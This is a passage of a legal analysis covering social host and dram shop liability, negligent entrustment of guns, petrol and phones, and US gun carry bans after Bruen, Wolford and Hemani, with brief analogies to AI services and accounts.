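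Under this statute, a low blood alcohol reading can defeat a claim against the host. If the guest's reading is below 0.10%, the law treats him as not visibly intoxicated in the host's presence, even if witnesses say otherwise. Between 0.10% and 0.15%, the law presumes the same thing but lets the victim prove otherwise. At 0.15% or more, there is no presumption for either side, so a high reading does not automatically establish the claim.

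Letting guests serve themselves does not necessarily protect the host. In *Dower v. Gamba* (1994), guests at a party put beer in a paddling pool that the hosts had filled with ice. One guest drank for six hours and then drove into a tree, injuring two passengers. The appeals court left a jury to decide whether the hosts had provided his beer.

### *Childs v. Desormeaux*

Dwight Courrier and Julie Zimmerman gave a New Year's Eve party at their home in Ottawa in 1998. Guests brought their own alcohol, and the hosts served only three-quarters of a bottle of champagne, at midnight. Desmond Desormeaux probably drank twelve beers in two and a half hours. The hosts knew that he was a heavy drinker and that he had driven drunk before. Courrier walked him to his car and asked, "Are you okay, brother?" Desormeaux answered, "No problem," and left with two passengers. With a blood alcohol level nearly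 three times the legal limit, he drove into oncoming traffic and hit another car, killing one of its passengers and paralysing Zoe Childs, a teenager, from the waist down.

Childs sued the hosts. According to York University's commentary *Childs v. Desormeaux*, Desormeaux had no insurance or assets, while the hosts had homeowners' insurance. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) that the hosts owed Childs no duty of care.

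Chief Justice McLachlin gave two reasons. First, Childs had not shown that the hosts could have foreseen her injury. The trial judge thought Desormeaux would have shown obvious signs of impairment, but did not find that the hosts knew, or should have known, that he was too drunk to drive. His history of drunk driving did not make it reasonably foreseeable that he would drive drunk that night. Although Courrier asked if he was okay, there was no evidence that Desormeaux seemed drunk during their short conversation.

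McLachlin's other reason would have defeated the claim even if the hosts had known. Childs complained that they had failed to stop Desormeaux from drinking and driving, and Canadian courts require people to intervene only in limited circumstances. They have imposed such duties on people who invite others into an obvious danger, people in charge of someone vulnerable, such as teachers, and people who serve the public. The last group includes bars, but a couple giving a party fits none of the three. Childs's lawyers replied that the hosts had contributed to the risk by organising the party, but McLachlin considered a party with alcohol too ordinary to count. A guest, she wrote, "does not park his autonomy at the door". The court had heard about a hostess who froze her guests' car keys in ice and released them when she saw fit, but McLachlin said that tort law had not yet gone that far.

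*Childs* and *Kelly* conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because Zak served alcohol to his guest in *Kelly*, while Courrier and Zimmerman provided little more than the venue in *Childs*. McLachlin expressly left open whether a Canadian host who keeps serving a visibly drunk guest, knowing that the guest will drive, owes a duty to other road users.

### Would these reasons spare a small bar?

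Suppose one woman owns and runs a village bar. She knows most of her customers, has no bouncer and earns little. If a reason for sparing hosts also applies to her, it cannot explain why the law treats hosts and bars differently.

Regulators can require a bartender to take a course on recognising drunkenness, and McLachlin counted this as a difference between bars and hosts. But a host may know the drinker much better than a bartender does. LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine, reports that Courrier and Desormeaux had met two or three times a month for twenty years and sometimes drank heavily together. Someone with that experience might notice a change that a trained bartender would miss in a stranger.

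Monitoring is a better reason, because the owner pours each drink and keeps a tab. On a crowded night, though, she may see less of any one customer than Zak saw of Gwinnell. According to an article summarised by the Office of Justice Programs, the case for holding hosts liable weakens as a gathering grows from one guest to hundreds. This effect of size has little to do with whether anyone is selling the drinks.

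Bars have less of an insurance advantage over private hosts than Garibaldi assumed. The commission found that homeowners' policies already covered hosts, and that there were so many policyholders that any rise in premiums would be minimal. Bars had a much smaller pool and were struggling to find affordable cover. In an invented example, $2 million in claims would cost a million homeowners $2 each, but 5,000 bars $400 each. Oregon had had a host liability law since 1979, with no apparent rise in the part of homeowners' premiums that covers such liability. Garibaldi was right, however, that many tenants have no such insurance.

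Respect for autonomy would spare bars from liability too, since their customers are adults just as a host's guests are. McLachlin answered that autonomy gives way when the supplier has a material role in the risk or a special relationship with the person in danger. Autonomy alone therefore cannot distinguish bars from hosts. She also saw no reason why others should bear the consequences of an adult's choice to drink, although Zoe Childs was already bearing them.

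Profit is a stronger reason to treat bars and private hosts differently. The village owner makes money on a customer's eighth whisky, while Zak paid for his guest's scotch himself. McLachlin called this a "perverse incentive", because the bar gains from excessive drinking and much of the harm falls on other people. Small bars have this incentive as much as large ones. Collecting money from guests for drinks at a party does not make the host a bar, at least in Minnesota, where the Supreme Court held in 1982 that the state's statute covers people in the business of providing liquor. But Wilentz was right that profit does not make the drink more dangerous. Bars need the threat of a lawsuit more than hosts do because they profit from overserving, but it does not follow that careless hosts should escape liability.

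The bar owner also has a licence to work in a regulated trade. The public relies on her to follow its rules, but nobody relies on Zak to keep the roads safe. This argument is partly circular, since people expect bars to stop serving drunk customers partly because the law has long required it. Even so, a licence and a profit are the two things that every bar has and a host lacks. The other reasons describe a typical bar and a typical party, and they can support the opposite conclusion in a particular case.

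### Minors, and liability for the place

Hosts have much less protection when the guest is under age. Even Garibaldi would have held a host liable for serving a minor. On the same day in 1983, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to hold the host of an adult guest liable but allowed a claim where the guest was a minor. The law gives less respect to a minor's choice to drink than to an adult's, even though a drunk 17-year-old is not obviously more dangerous to a cyclist than a drunk 40-year-old. A host can also usually learn a guest's age more easily than he can judge how drunk the guest is. General Code, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that 31 states allow claims against hosts for harm done by underage drinkers.

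New Jersey's 1987 statute covers only guests old enough to drink, so judges still develop the rules for younger ones. In *Estate of Brandon Tyler Narleski v. Nicholas Gomes* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 2020), Mark Zwierzynski, aged 19, let friends drink in his bedroom while his mother was out. Narleski, also 19, had bought the vodka. Zwierzynski handed Nicholas Gomes, 20, a cup, and Gomes poured himself two drinks. Gomes then crashed his car and killed Narleski, his passenger. The court held that Zwierzynski could be liable because he controlled who came in, even though he owned neither the vodka nor the house. A jury would still have to find, among other things, that he knowingly let a visibly drunk guest drink, should have known that the guest would drive, and took no reasonable steps to stop him.

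Local social host ordinances go further, because they penalise whoever controls the place and do not depend on anyone getting hurt. Uplift Irondequoit's *Underage Social Access to Alcohol* describes a law in Monroe County, New York, that forbids adults to knowingly allow anyone under 21 to drink at their home. A father who knows that his daughter's friends are drinking vodka they brought can be fined even if he stays upstairs, and repeated violations can lead to up to a year in jail. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says many states have similar laws. Ohio also forbids property owners to allow such drinking, but Prevention Action Alliance's *Parents' Role in Preventing Underage Drinking and Social Hosting* (2025) lists exceptions, including one for drinking in the presence of the young person's own parent. North Dakota Health and Human Services compared laws from several states and found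 that hosts are generally not guilty if they act to end the party, for example by calling the police.

Some evidence suggests that these laws work. A 2014 study linked strict versions to less underage drinking at parties, according to *Impact of Strict Social Host Laws on Underage Drinking*, a summary by Responsibility.org, which supports such laws. However, people in places that pass strict laws may already disapprove more strongly of teenage drinking.

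### From drinks to other goods

The same considerations can apply to a chainsaw. A tool-hire shop resembles a bar because it earns money from each rental, deals with the public and can refuse a customer who appears drunk. A neighbour who leaves his shed open for friends to borrow what they like resembles Courrier and Zimmerman. Someone who shares an AI account with a flatmate also resembles them, though more loosely. If the neighbour starts the saw and hands it to a man he can see is drunk, he is in Zak's position, and not charging a fee is a much weaker excuse.

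The supplier's knowledge of the borrower's present condition matters more than the borrower's reputation. After *Childs*, having heard about the borrower's drunken accident last summer would probably not be enough on its own. But it could add weight to what the supplier sees today, as a regular's known habits did against the hotel in *Jordan House*. If the borrower is a 12-year-old, neither the shop nor the neighbour can claim to have merely respected an adult's choice.

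## Handing a car, a gun or fuel to someone unfit to use it

If the tool-hire shop rents a chainsaw to a drunk customer and he hurts a passer-by, the passer-by would sue the shop for negligent entrustment. This rule makes a supplier liable for handing a thing to someone it knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. It also covers Owen, who gave his car keys to a drunk friend. Nearly every American state recognises the rule, and most of the cases concern borrowed cars. States disagree about whether it also covers sales, which matters a great deal for guns and fuel.

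### Section 390 and its elements

Many courts take the rule from section 390 of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), which applies to anyone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable piece of property. The supplier is liable if he knows or has reason to know that the recipient is likely, "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise", to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. Courts have read "or otherwise" to include drunkenness and mental illness. The drafters' comments also include a recipient with a "fixed purpose to misuse" the thing, such as a sober adult who plans to hurt someone.

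The drafters count sellers and donors as suppliers, as well as lenders, and a supplier need not own the thing supplied. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court described an earlier case in which a bystander was liable for handing a gun to its owner during a fistfight.

The supplier must also control the thing. Section 308, a companion rule, covers permitting someone to use a thing or engage in an activity "under the control of the actor". The drafters explain that the supplier must have reason to believe that withholding consent would prevent the use. In New Mexico, a claim against a man whose wife had hit the plaintiff's vehicle failed because he neither owned nor controlled the vehicle she was driving. Control largely serves the purpose that a special relationship serves elsewhere in negligence law. In *Morris v. Giant Four Corners, Inc* (2021), a majority of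 the New Mexico Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who proves entrustment does not need to prove such a relationship.

The supplier's knowledge must concern the particular recipient. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, victims' families sued the companies that made and sold the gunman's rifle, which his mother had bought. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected their entrustment claim in 2019 because the families had not alleged that the companies had any reason to think she would share the rifle with her son, or that he was especially likely to misuse it. Everytown Law's *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers from the legal arm of a gun-control group, covers this ruling and a federal case in New York in which the judge rejected the argument that a shop should not sell AR-15 rifles at all.

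Finally, the harm must come from the unfitness. If the drunk customer's chainsaw injures a passer-by because a badly made chain snaps, his drunkenness is irrelevant. The passer-by would have to sue the manufacturer instead.

### A rifle for a drunk customer

Thomas Knapp left a Florida bar at about 8:30 one evening in December 1987. By his own account, he had drunk a fifth of whiskey (about three-quarters of a litre) and a case of beer since the morning. He drove to a K-Mart, bought a .22 rifle and a box of bullets, and returned to the bar. When his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, left with friends, he followed them and rammed their car off the road. He then shot her at the base of the neck, leaving her permanently paralysed.

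The clerk testified that Knapp had not seemed drunk and that K-Mart's policy forbade selling guns to drunk customers. But Knapp's writing on the federal firearms form was illegible, so the clerk filled in another form for him and had him initial the answers. Kitchen's experts said that anyone who had drunk as much as Knapp would have been obviously intoxicated. That inference alone would not have satisfied the Texas court in *Raoger*, but the illegible form is direct evidence of Knapp's condition at the counter. The jury found K-Mart negligent and awarded substantial damages.

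An appeals court overturned the verdict in *K-Mart Corp. v. Kitchen* (1995). Florida's legislature had made it a crime to use a gun while drunk but, unlike some other states, had not banned selling one to a drunk customer. The judges thought they should not extend liability further than the legislature had.

The state's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the criminal statutes showed a public policy against combining alcohol and guns, and that nothing in them protected gun sellers from civil claims, whereas the legislature had expressly limited the civil liability of alcohol sellers. The court also relied on an old Florida rule that people who deal in guns must take the "highest degree of care". A Florida appeals court had already allowed a similar claim in 1978, against a shop that sold a rifle to a giggling woman who had repeatedly aimed it at the clerk's head, and who killed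 a man shortly after the sale.

Kitchen still faced a second trial. The appeals court had also ordered one because the trial judge told jurors that a breach of K-Mart's own policy was evidence of negligence, and the Supreme Court left that order in place. One practical argument for keeping such evidence from a jury is that shops have a reason not to write safety rules if breaking them counts against the shop.

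### A mother's warning and the federal gun law

On 25 June 2012, Janet Delana called Odessa Gun & Pawn in Missouri and begged the manager, Derrick Dady, not to sell a gun to her daughter, Colby Weathers. She told him that Weathers was severely mentally ill, and that she had bought a gun there the month before and attempted suicide. Delana gave him her daughter's full name, date of birth and social security number, and predicted that Weathers would try again when her disability payment arrived. Two days later, Dady sold Weathers a gun and ammunition. Within an hour, Weathers shot and killed her father, Tex Delana. A court later accepted her plea of not guilty by reason of mental disease or defect.

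A supplier could hardly have clearer notice, and Dady even recognised Weathers from her previous purchase. But Weathers had passed the background check, and the shop's owner had told his staff never to refuse a customer who passed.

Before Janet Delana could rely on that notice, she had to show that a federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, did not bar her claim. Congress passed it after a wave of lawsuits by cities against the gun industry, according to the public radio station KCUR (2016). The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bars lawsuits against gun manufacturers and sellers for harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun, with six groups of exceptions. One allows some claims over defective guns, and another allows claims against companies that cause the harm by knowingly breaking the laws on gun sales.

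The act also lets victims sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which it defines in much the same way as section 390. The seller must know, or "reasonably should know", that the recipient is likely to use the gun in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of injury, and the recipient must then do so. Congress shielded the industry from ordinary negligence claims but kept the duty that depends on what a seller knows about a customer. A shop can meet that duty when it makes a sale, but it could do much less about a city's complaint that the industry as a whole puts too many guns into circulation. The exception does not help a victim sue a manufacturer that is not also a seller.

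In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously held that the act barred Delana's ordinary negligence claim but not her entrustment claim. The act only preserves entrustment claims and does not create them, so she also needed one under Missouri law. The trial judge had ruled that Missouri did not allow such claims against sellers. The Supreme Court disagreed because section 390 applies to anyone who "supplies" a thing, whether by sale or loan. It also cited a 1920 Missouri case in which a shop was liable for selling dangerous fireworks to two young children. The court sent Delana's entrustment claim back to the trial court without deciding whether CED Sales was liable.

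The plaintiff in *Delana* would have lost at this stage in Texas. The Texas Supreme Court held in *In re Academy* (2021) that state law does not allow entrustment claims against sellers, so the federal exception has no state claim to preserve there. According to Everytown Law's guide, most states that have considered the question allow these claims, as Missouri does. Everytown Law advocates for one side, but the long list of agreeing decisions cited in *Delana* supports its account.

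According to Everytown Law, the first gun shop to go to trial after the act lost under the exception. The Milwaukee shop had made an obvious "straw" sale, in which the buyer illegally acquires the gun for somebody else. Two police officers were later shot, and the jury awarded them $5.7 million. A discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would amend the act's definitions and have courts dismiss any pending lawsuits that it bars.

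### Petrol for a drunk driver

During a night of drinking in December 2011, Andy Denny ran out of petrol near Tohatchi, New Mexico. He and his passenger walked to a petrol station. The clerk at first refused to sell them anything because they were drunk, but then sold them a gallon of water. They emptied the container, and the clerk sold them a gallon of petrol to put in it. They walked back to the car, drove it to the station and bought nine gallons more. After dropping off his passenger, Denny crossed the centre line and killed Marcellino Morris, who was driving the other way.

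Morris's father sued the station's owner in Navajo Nation courts, which held that he had sued too late, and in a New Mexico state court. The owner moved the state case to federal court, and the federal appeals judges asked New Mexico's highest court whether the station owed other road users a duty. That court held, by three votes to one, that a station must not sell petrol to a driver it knows, or has reason to know, is drunk. Justice Bacon, for the majority, saw "no meaningful difference" between giving a drunk person car keys and giving him the fuel to drive. New Mexico already held sellers of alcohol liable for drunk driving. Liability for petrol would also compensate victims when the driver could not, and stations could spread the cost by raising prices slightly. Without liability, stations would have a financial incentive to serve everyone. The Tennessee Supreme Court had reached the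 same result in 2005.

The station's owner worried that it would have to investigate its customers. Bacon answered that ordinary people can recognise drunkenness and that the clerk need only notice what a routine sale reveals. Most drivers pay at the pump and never meet a clerk, but she did not consider this a reason to deny the duty. She thought it bore on whether the station had reason to know a driver was drunk, which was a question for the jury.

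Justice Barbara Vigil dissented. She would have applied entrustment only to loans and left sales to the legislature, which had not restricted petrol sales. A shop assistant who has to judge strangers may refuse a customer with epilepsy, or use safety as a pretext for racism. Vigil cited a report that an attendant had refused to fill a Black customer's petrol can because he suspected arson. A drunk man with a can may just want to run a generator. She also saw no obvious limit to the new duty. A car needs tyres and a battery as well as petrol, so the duty might extend to mechanics, parts shops and charging stations for electric cars. And if liability depends on having an "opportunity to observe" customers, a busy station might take down its cameras to avoid it.

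The majority has the better argument on these facts. The clerk had already recognised that the men were drunk, and when they came back in the car, he or a colleague had good reason to suspect that one of them was driving. Vigil's objections are much stronger when staff only glimpse a customer through a window, and the majority gave stations little guidance for that situation. The majority did not decide whether this station had been careless.

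### A phone in a moving car

On Christmas Eve 2014, the Modisette family had stopped on a Texas motorway because of police activity ahead. Garrett Wilhelm, who was using Apple's FaceTime video-calling app on his iPhone, drove into them at full speed, killing five-year-old Moriah Modisette. Apple had applied in 2008 for a patent on technology to disable some phone functions while the user was driving, and received it months before releasing Wilhelm's model. The family argued that Apple should have used the technology to block FaceTime.

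In *Modisette v. Apple Inc* (2018), the California Court of Appeal unanimously ruled for Apple. California law presumes that everyone must take reasonable care, so the court asked whether public policy justified an exception. It accepted that the crash was foreseeable and that preventing future harm favoured a duty. But it found the link between the phone's design and the injuries too tenuous, because Apple had only made Wilhelm's conduct possible, as the maker of a map or a hot cup of coffee might. It also found the burden too great, because a duty to lock phones might prevent uses that California allows drivers, including hands-free calls. The family's product liability claim failed for lack of proximate cause, because Wilhelm had chosen to take his attention off the road.

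The point about causation is hard to reconcile with *Morris*, because petrol also does no more than make driving possible. The difference in what each supplier knew explains the two outcomes better. The clerk in Tohatchi had a drunk man in front of him, whereas Apple knew that some of its millions of customers would misuse their phones but had no warning about Wilhelm. The Modisettes did not plead negligent entrustment, and on these facts it would probably have failed for lack of knowledge. The decision therefore protects a company that sells the same design to everyone, but it is much less relevant to a company that learns that a particular customer is dangerous and keeps supplying him.

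### Can a supplier entrust a service, or information?

Section 390 covers the supply of chattels, so a company that supplies only a service can argue that it has entrusted nothing. The plaintiff can respond with section 308, which also covers permission to "engage in an activity". For example, a shooting range that lets a drunk customer fire his own pistol supplies no weapon, but it controls the activity and could send him home. The wording matters even less under the Third Restatement, which absorbs negligent entrustment into section 19's broader rule about enabling someone else's misconduct.

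Courts have nevertheless been slow to extend negligent entrustment beyond physical goods. Vigil's dissent cites a New Mexico case in which a mortgage lender was not liable for negligently entrusting a borrower with funds. In 1999, the New Mexico Supreme Court also refused to make a landlord liable for leasing a water park to an incompetent tenant. It refused because the proposed rule gave landlords too little guidance about when to investigate a tenant, though it did not object to the idea in principle.

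Information is a harder case. Suppose a man tells a locksmith that a particular lock is on his ex-wife's door, and the locksmith teaches him to open it. The locksmith plainly knows that the man is dangerous, but he hands over no object and controls nothing once the lesson ends. Calling this entrustment stretches the word. The ex-wife would do better to argue ordinary negligence, because the locksmith helped create the risk. An AI agent falls between the range and the locksmith, because it gives its user information but also carries out tasks on systems that the provider can stop. The pending entrustment claim against OpenAI, over a dangerous user's restored account, raises this problem.

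### Sold outright, or still under the supplier's control

Courts that exclude sales from negligent entrustment reason that only someone who keeps a right to control a thing can entrust it. A Texas court wrote in 1956 that a vendor "does not entrust; he sells his chattel". This reasoning is unconvincing when applied to the moment of supply, because K-Mart had complete control of the rifle until the clerk handed it to Knapp. Refusing the sale would have been easier than getting back a rifle it had lent.

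The distinction between sale and rental makes more sense after the handover. If Janet Delana had phoned an hour after the sale, Dady could have called the police, but he would have had no right to demand the gun back. A tool-hire shop can demand its tool back if its contract lets it end a rental at any time. Suppose a customer's wife phones on the second day to say he is drunk and threatening the neighbours with the chainsaw. The shop is still permitting him to use it, which is the conduct that section 308 describes. It should at least have to tell him to stop and try to recover the saw. This would extend *Kitchen*, *Delana* and *Morris*, which all concern the moment of supply, but only by applying the same test to information that arrives later. The Texas objection to sales would not help the shop, because it still owns the saw.

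A supplier should not have to monitor every user just because it can withdraw what it supplied. New Mexico's court noted that ordinary care in entrusting chattels has not required investigation. In *Modisette*, the family pointed out that Apple had since introduced a feature that silenced notifications while a user was driving. The judges replied that this did not make the connection between Apple's conduct and the crash any closer. A warning about a user may also be false, perhaps sent by a vindictive former husband, and withdrawing something a person relies on for work can do real damage. A reasonable supplier would therefore have to weigh the warning's credibility, and might suspend the use while it checks.

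A provider that can close a user's account is closer to the hire shop than to K-Mart, so what it learns about the user months after he signs up can matter as much as what it knew at the start.

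## How bans on carrying guns in bars and other venues work

A carry ban prohibits bringing a weapon into a given kind of place, such as a bar. In its simplest form, it applies to sober customers too, so nobody at the door has to decide whether a particular customer is fit to have a gun. Thomas Knapp bought his rifle at K-Mart and then drove back to the bar where he had been drinking. Negligent entrustment applies to K-Mart's sale of the rifle, while a carry ban would apply if Knapp brought it into the bar. Because the ban applies only inside the bar, it could not have protected Deborah Kitchen, whom Knapp shot after she had left.

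### Four designs

The Texas Penal Code makes it a crime to carry a gun into a business that earns 51 percent or more of its income from alcohol drunk on the premises. The state's alcohol regulator decides which businesses meet that test. Their owners cannot opt out, and they must post a red "51%" sign, which the epidemiologist Paul Reeping describes in *The Role of Gun-Free Zones in Reducing Firearm Violence*. A carrier who passes no sign and does not know about the ban has a defence if he leaves promptly once someone in charge tells him to. Otherwise he faces two to ten years in prison. The police enforce the ban against carriers, and the regulator enforces it against the bar, which can lose its licence for knowingly letting a customer keep his gun.

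The share of a venue's income that comes from alcohol is a rough guide to how much people drink there. A hypothetical steakhouse takes in $2 million a year, $900,000 of it from alcohol, and a small bar takes in $300,000, $180,000 of it from alcohol. The Texas ban covers the bar, at 60 percent, but not the steakhouse, at 45 percent, although the steakhouse sells five times as much alcohol. The ban also applies to a licence holder who brings a pistol to the bar and drinks only lemonade. Wisconsin would let her in, because its ban on handguns in taverns exempts licence holders who are not drinking. That rule matches the danger more closely, but enforcing it requires someone to notice both that a customer has a concealed pistol and that she is drinking.

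In most other buildings, Wisconsin lets the owner decide whether to allow guns. An owner who wants to ban them must tell the carrier directly or post a sign at least five inches by seven near every entrance. Anyone who carries a gun past the sign commits trespass and faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000. In practice, staff have to spot the gun, ask the carrier to leave and call the police if he refuses. Since most carriers conceal their guns, the ban depends mainly on people choosing to obey the sign.

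Hawaii tried to treat a property owner's silence as a refusal to allow guns. Under the law at issue in the US Supreme Court's *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026), a licensed carrier could not take a gun onto someone else's private property, including a shop or petrol station, without express permission. The owner could give permission with a clear sign or in unambiguous words to the carrier. This is a default rule, meaning it applies when the owner has said nothing. A carrier who brought a gun in without permission risked prosecution or the loss of his licence, while the owner faced no penalty for allowing or refusing guns. Hawaii separately banned guns from restaurants that serve alcohol, whatever their owners wanted, so the default mattered mostly elsewhere.

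A ban can also depend on the person's condition instead of the place. In Wisconsin it is a misdemeanour to go armed while under the influence of an intoxicant, which the state defines as a material loss of the ability to handle a gun. The maximum penalty is nine months in jail and a $10,000 fine. The rule applies in a bar, on the street or at home, and no one has to post a sign. In 2021 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had armed himself in his own flat after drinking and quarrelling with his flatmates. This is the only one of the four designs that targets impairment directly, and it puts no duty on the bar. Even if a bartender has watched a customer drink and seen his gun, enforcement falls to the police, who often arrive after something has gone wrong.

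### *Bruen* and sensitive places

New York used to give carry licences only to people who showed "proper cause", a special need to defend themselves. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down this requirement by six votes to three and held that the Second Amendment protects carrying a handgun outside the home. Reeping explains that some states, no longer able to keep most people from carrying guns, turned to regulating where people could carry them. New York declared Times Square a gun-free zone within days of the ruling.

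*Bruen* also set the test that every carry ban now has to pass. A court starts with the amendment's text and asks whether the person is one of "the people", whether the weapon is an "arm", and whether the law restricts keeping or carrying it. If so, the law is presumptively unconstitutional. The government can still save it by showing that it fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation, usually by finding old laws that are "relevantly similar" in how and why they restrict people. The match doesn't have to be exact. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on guns for people under domestic violence restraining orders, although the founders had no such law.

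Proof that a ban saves lives is irrelevant to both steps. A state could prove that banning guns in bars halves shootings there and still lose in court because it could not cite a similar eighteenth-century law.

Gun bans are easier to defend in places the Supreme Court has called "sensitive". In 2008 it gave schools and government buildings as examples, and in *Bruen* it added legislatures, polling places and courthouses. Governments may argue that other places are sensitive by analogy to these, but the court also warned that New York could not treat all of Manhattan as sensitive just because it is crowded and well policed. In 2024, federal appeals courts upheld New York's and Hawaii's bans on guns in places that serve alcohol. Other bans have done worse in court. According to Reeping, disputes about places have grown from 4 to 17 percent of gun cases since *Bruen*, and the challengers' success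 rate has risen from 18 to 69 percent.

### Hawaii's default rule at the Supreme Court

Three Maui residents with carry permits, and a group with similar members, challenged Hawaii's default rule. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the rule as applied to private property open to the public.

Justice Alito, writing for the majority, started from the common-law rule that a shop open to the public gives everybody an implied licence to enter, armed or not, until the owner gives notice that someone is unwelcome. Hawaii had reversed this default by barring guns unless the owner allowed them. Owners could admit or exclude guns under either rule, but Alito thought the default often decided whether guns were allowed, because many owners do not care or have never thought about it. Others might have no objection but would hesitate to put up a "Guns Welcome" sign for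 fear of losing customers. He imagined a woman with a violent ex-boyfriend who carries a pistol while she buys petrol, lunch and groceries, and who could be "a criminal at least six times over" by evening under Hawaii's rule.

That burden was enough for the first step of *Bruen*, so Hawaii needed historical support. It offered colonial laws, beginning with one from Pennsylvania in 1721, that forbade carrying guns on other people's land without permission. Alito replied that these laws were about poaching and covered land with game, not shops. Hawaii also cited an 1865 Louisiana statute, which was part of the state's Black Code, a set of laws meant to keep freed slaves in subjection. The majority gave it no weight. Hawaii could not rely on its own long history of strict gun laws either, since the Second Amendment means the same thing in every state.

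Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought the case was about property. Everyone agreed that nobody may take a gun into a shop against the owner's wishes. She argued that states have always decided how owners express those wishes and have changed the rules before. English law required farmers to keep their animals off a neighbour's unfenced land, but the American colonies made the neighbour build a fence instead. Justice Kagan dissented separately. She thought the colonial laws had set the same default for a similar enough reason, the harm that armed visitors can do on someone else's land.

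Alito argues persuasively that the default determines where people can carry guns. Six appeals judges had calculated that Hawaii's rules together banned handguns, outright or by default, on 96.4 percent of the publicly accessible land in Maui County, though the state objected that the figure included places such as parks and beaches. But if the default matters because owners rarely state their wishes, it also matters which default is closer to what they want. Jackson cited a national survey in which only 44.2 percent of people thought customers should be able to carry guns into shops by default. The survey covered the public rather than shopkeepers, but it gives some reason to think that the common-law rule goes against many owners' wishes. A website owner who would rather not admit AI agents has a similar interest in whether silence is treated as consent, and no constitutional right to carry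 arms weighs against that interest.

California, Maryland, New Jersey and New York had adopted similar defaults, which are now hard to defend. Owners in all five states can still ban guns by putting up a sign. The court did not review Hawaii's outright ban on guns in places that serve alcohol, and Justice Barrett's concurrence offers some support for such bans. She read the poaching laws as showing that states may adopt "focused regulations" for places prone to a particular abuse of guns. In her view, Hawaii's default failed because it covered hardware stores as well as places prone to such abuse. No other justice joined that part of her opinion, but her principle seems to fit a bar full of drunk customers.

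### Drug users and people who are drunk now

A week before *Wolford*, the court ruled on a ban that applies to certain people wherever they are. Federal law forbids anyone who is an "unlawful user" of a controlled substance to have a gun. Ali Hemani told federal agents that he used marijuana about every other day, and he surrendered a gun he kept at home. The government charged him on that basis alone with a crime that carries up to 15 years in prison.

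In *United States v. Hemani* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Hemani. Justice Gorsuch wrote for seven justices, while Justice Alito, joined by Justice Kagan, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. The government had compared Hemani to the "habitual drunkards" whom early American laws sent to workhouses or asylums. Gorsuch answered that the term then meant someone so often incapacitated that he could not run his own affairs, and that many Americans drank heavily without meeting that definition. Those laws mostly aimed to suppress idleness and vice or to protect the drunkard's family, not to prevent shootings. They also usually gave him a hearing before he lost anything. The modern ban applied automatically, regardless of the drug or how little of it a person took.

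The ruling leaves open whether the government may disarm addicts or people who are "presently intoxicated". The government might even convict a marijuana user if it could prove that his drug use makes him dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) notes that the federal appeals court for Texas, which had ruled against similar prosecutions, accepted that history supports disarming people who are actively intoxicated. Wisconsin's ban on going armed while drunk is therefore easier to defend under the Constitution than the federal ban on drug users, even though the Wisconsin court upheld it in 2021 using a balancing test that *Bruen* has since abolished.

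*Hemani* limits what the state may do to a gun owner and does not govern whom a shop or bar may serve. But the ruling distinguishes a person's habit from their present condition, much as *Childs* did for a party guest.

### What the owner owes a customer who is shot

Fining the person who carried the gun does little for a customer who is shot. The customer may be able to sue the venue's owner under premises liability, the part of negligence law that covers the condition and safety of a property. A business has a special relationship with its customers, so it must take reasonable care to protect them from crimes it can foresee. That duty mostly ends at the edge of the property, so someone shot three streets away would need a dram shop claim or something similar.

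Courts disagree about how much warning makes a crime foreseeable. Some look for similar crimes at the same place, some consider everything the owner knew, including the state of the neighbourhood, and others balance the risk against the cost of preventing it. The Louisiana Supreme Court used the balancing approach in *Posecai v. Wal-Mart* (1999), after a robber took about $19,000 worth of jewellery from a customer in a store's car park. The court held that the store had no duty to provide guards, because there had been only three predatory crimes there in six and a half years.

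A bar often learns that a customer is dangerous from what happens that evening. In the 2013 Iowa assault case, staff stopped serving a customer who had taunted another man, and the other man later hit him in the car park. The Iowa Supreme Court thought a jury should decide whether the bar had done enough. By the same reasoning, in a state where carrying is lawful, a licensed pistol under a jacket is weak evidence that its owner is about to commit a crime, but it becomes strong evidence if he has had eight drinks and is threatening the next table. A bar that ignored him then would risk liability whether or not it had posted a sign banning guns.

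A victim whose only complaint is that the owner didn't ban guns has to show that a ban would have made a difference. That is difficult if the attacker planned the shooting. After a gunman killed twelve people at a Colorado cinema in 2012, survivors and relatives sued the chain over its security. A federal judge ended their case in 2016, reasoning that the killer's elaborate preparations were the predominant cause. The victim has a better argument when two customers quarrel and one happens to be armed, since he might well have left his gun in the car if a sign had prohibited guns.

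### Immunity for owners who allow guns

Wisconsin has removed much of this risk for owners who allow concealed weapons. Under its 2011 law legalising concealed carry, anyone who does not ban them on their property "is immune from any liability arising from its decision". The immunity also covers employers who let their staff carry, but not owners who put up a sign banning the weapons.

A no-guns sign does not automatically make the owner liable. A customer shot in a gun-free café must still prove that the attack was foreseeable and that the owner was careless. But he can try a claim that the law bars against owners who allow guns, perhaps by arguing that the café disarmed him and then failed to protect him. An owner who has no strong feelings about the issue and wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore probably allow guns. As introduced, a 2016 Tennessee bill would have gone further by making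 owners who banned guns responsible for the safety of the permit holders they had disarmed. The version that passed instead gives legal protection to owners who do not ban guns, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

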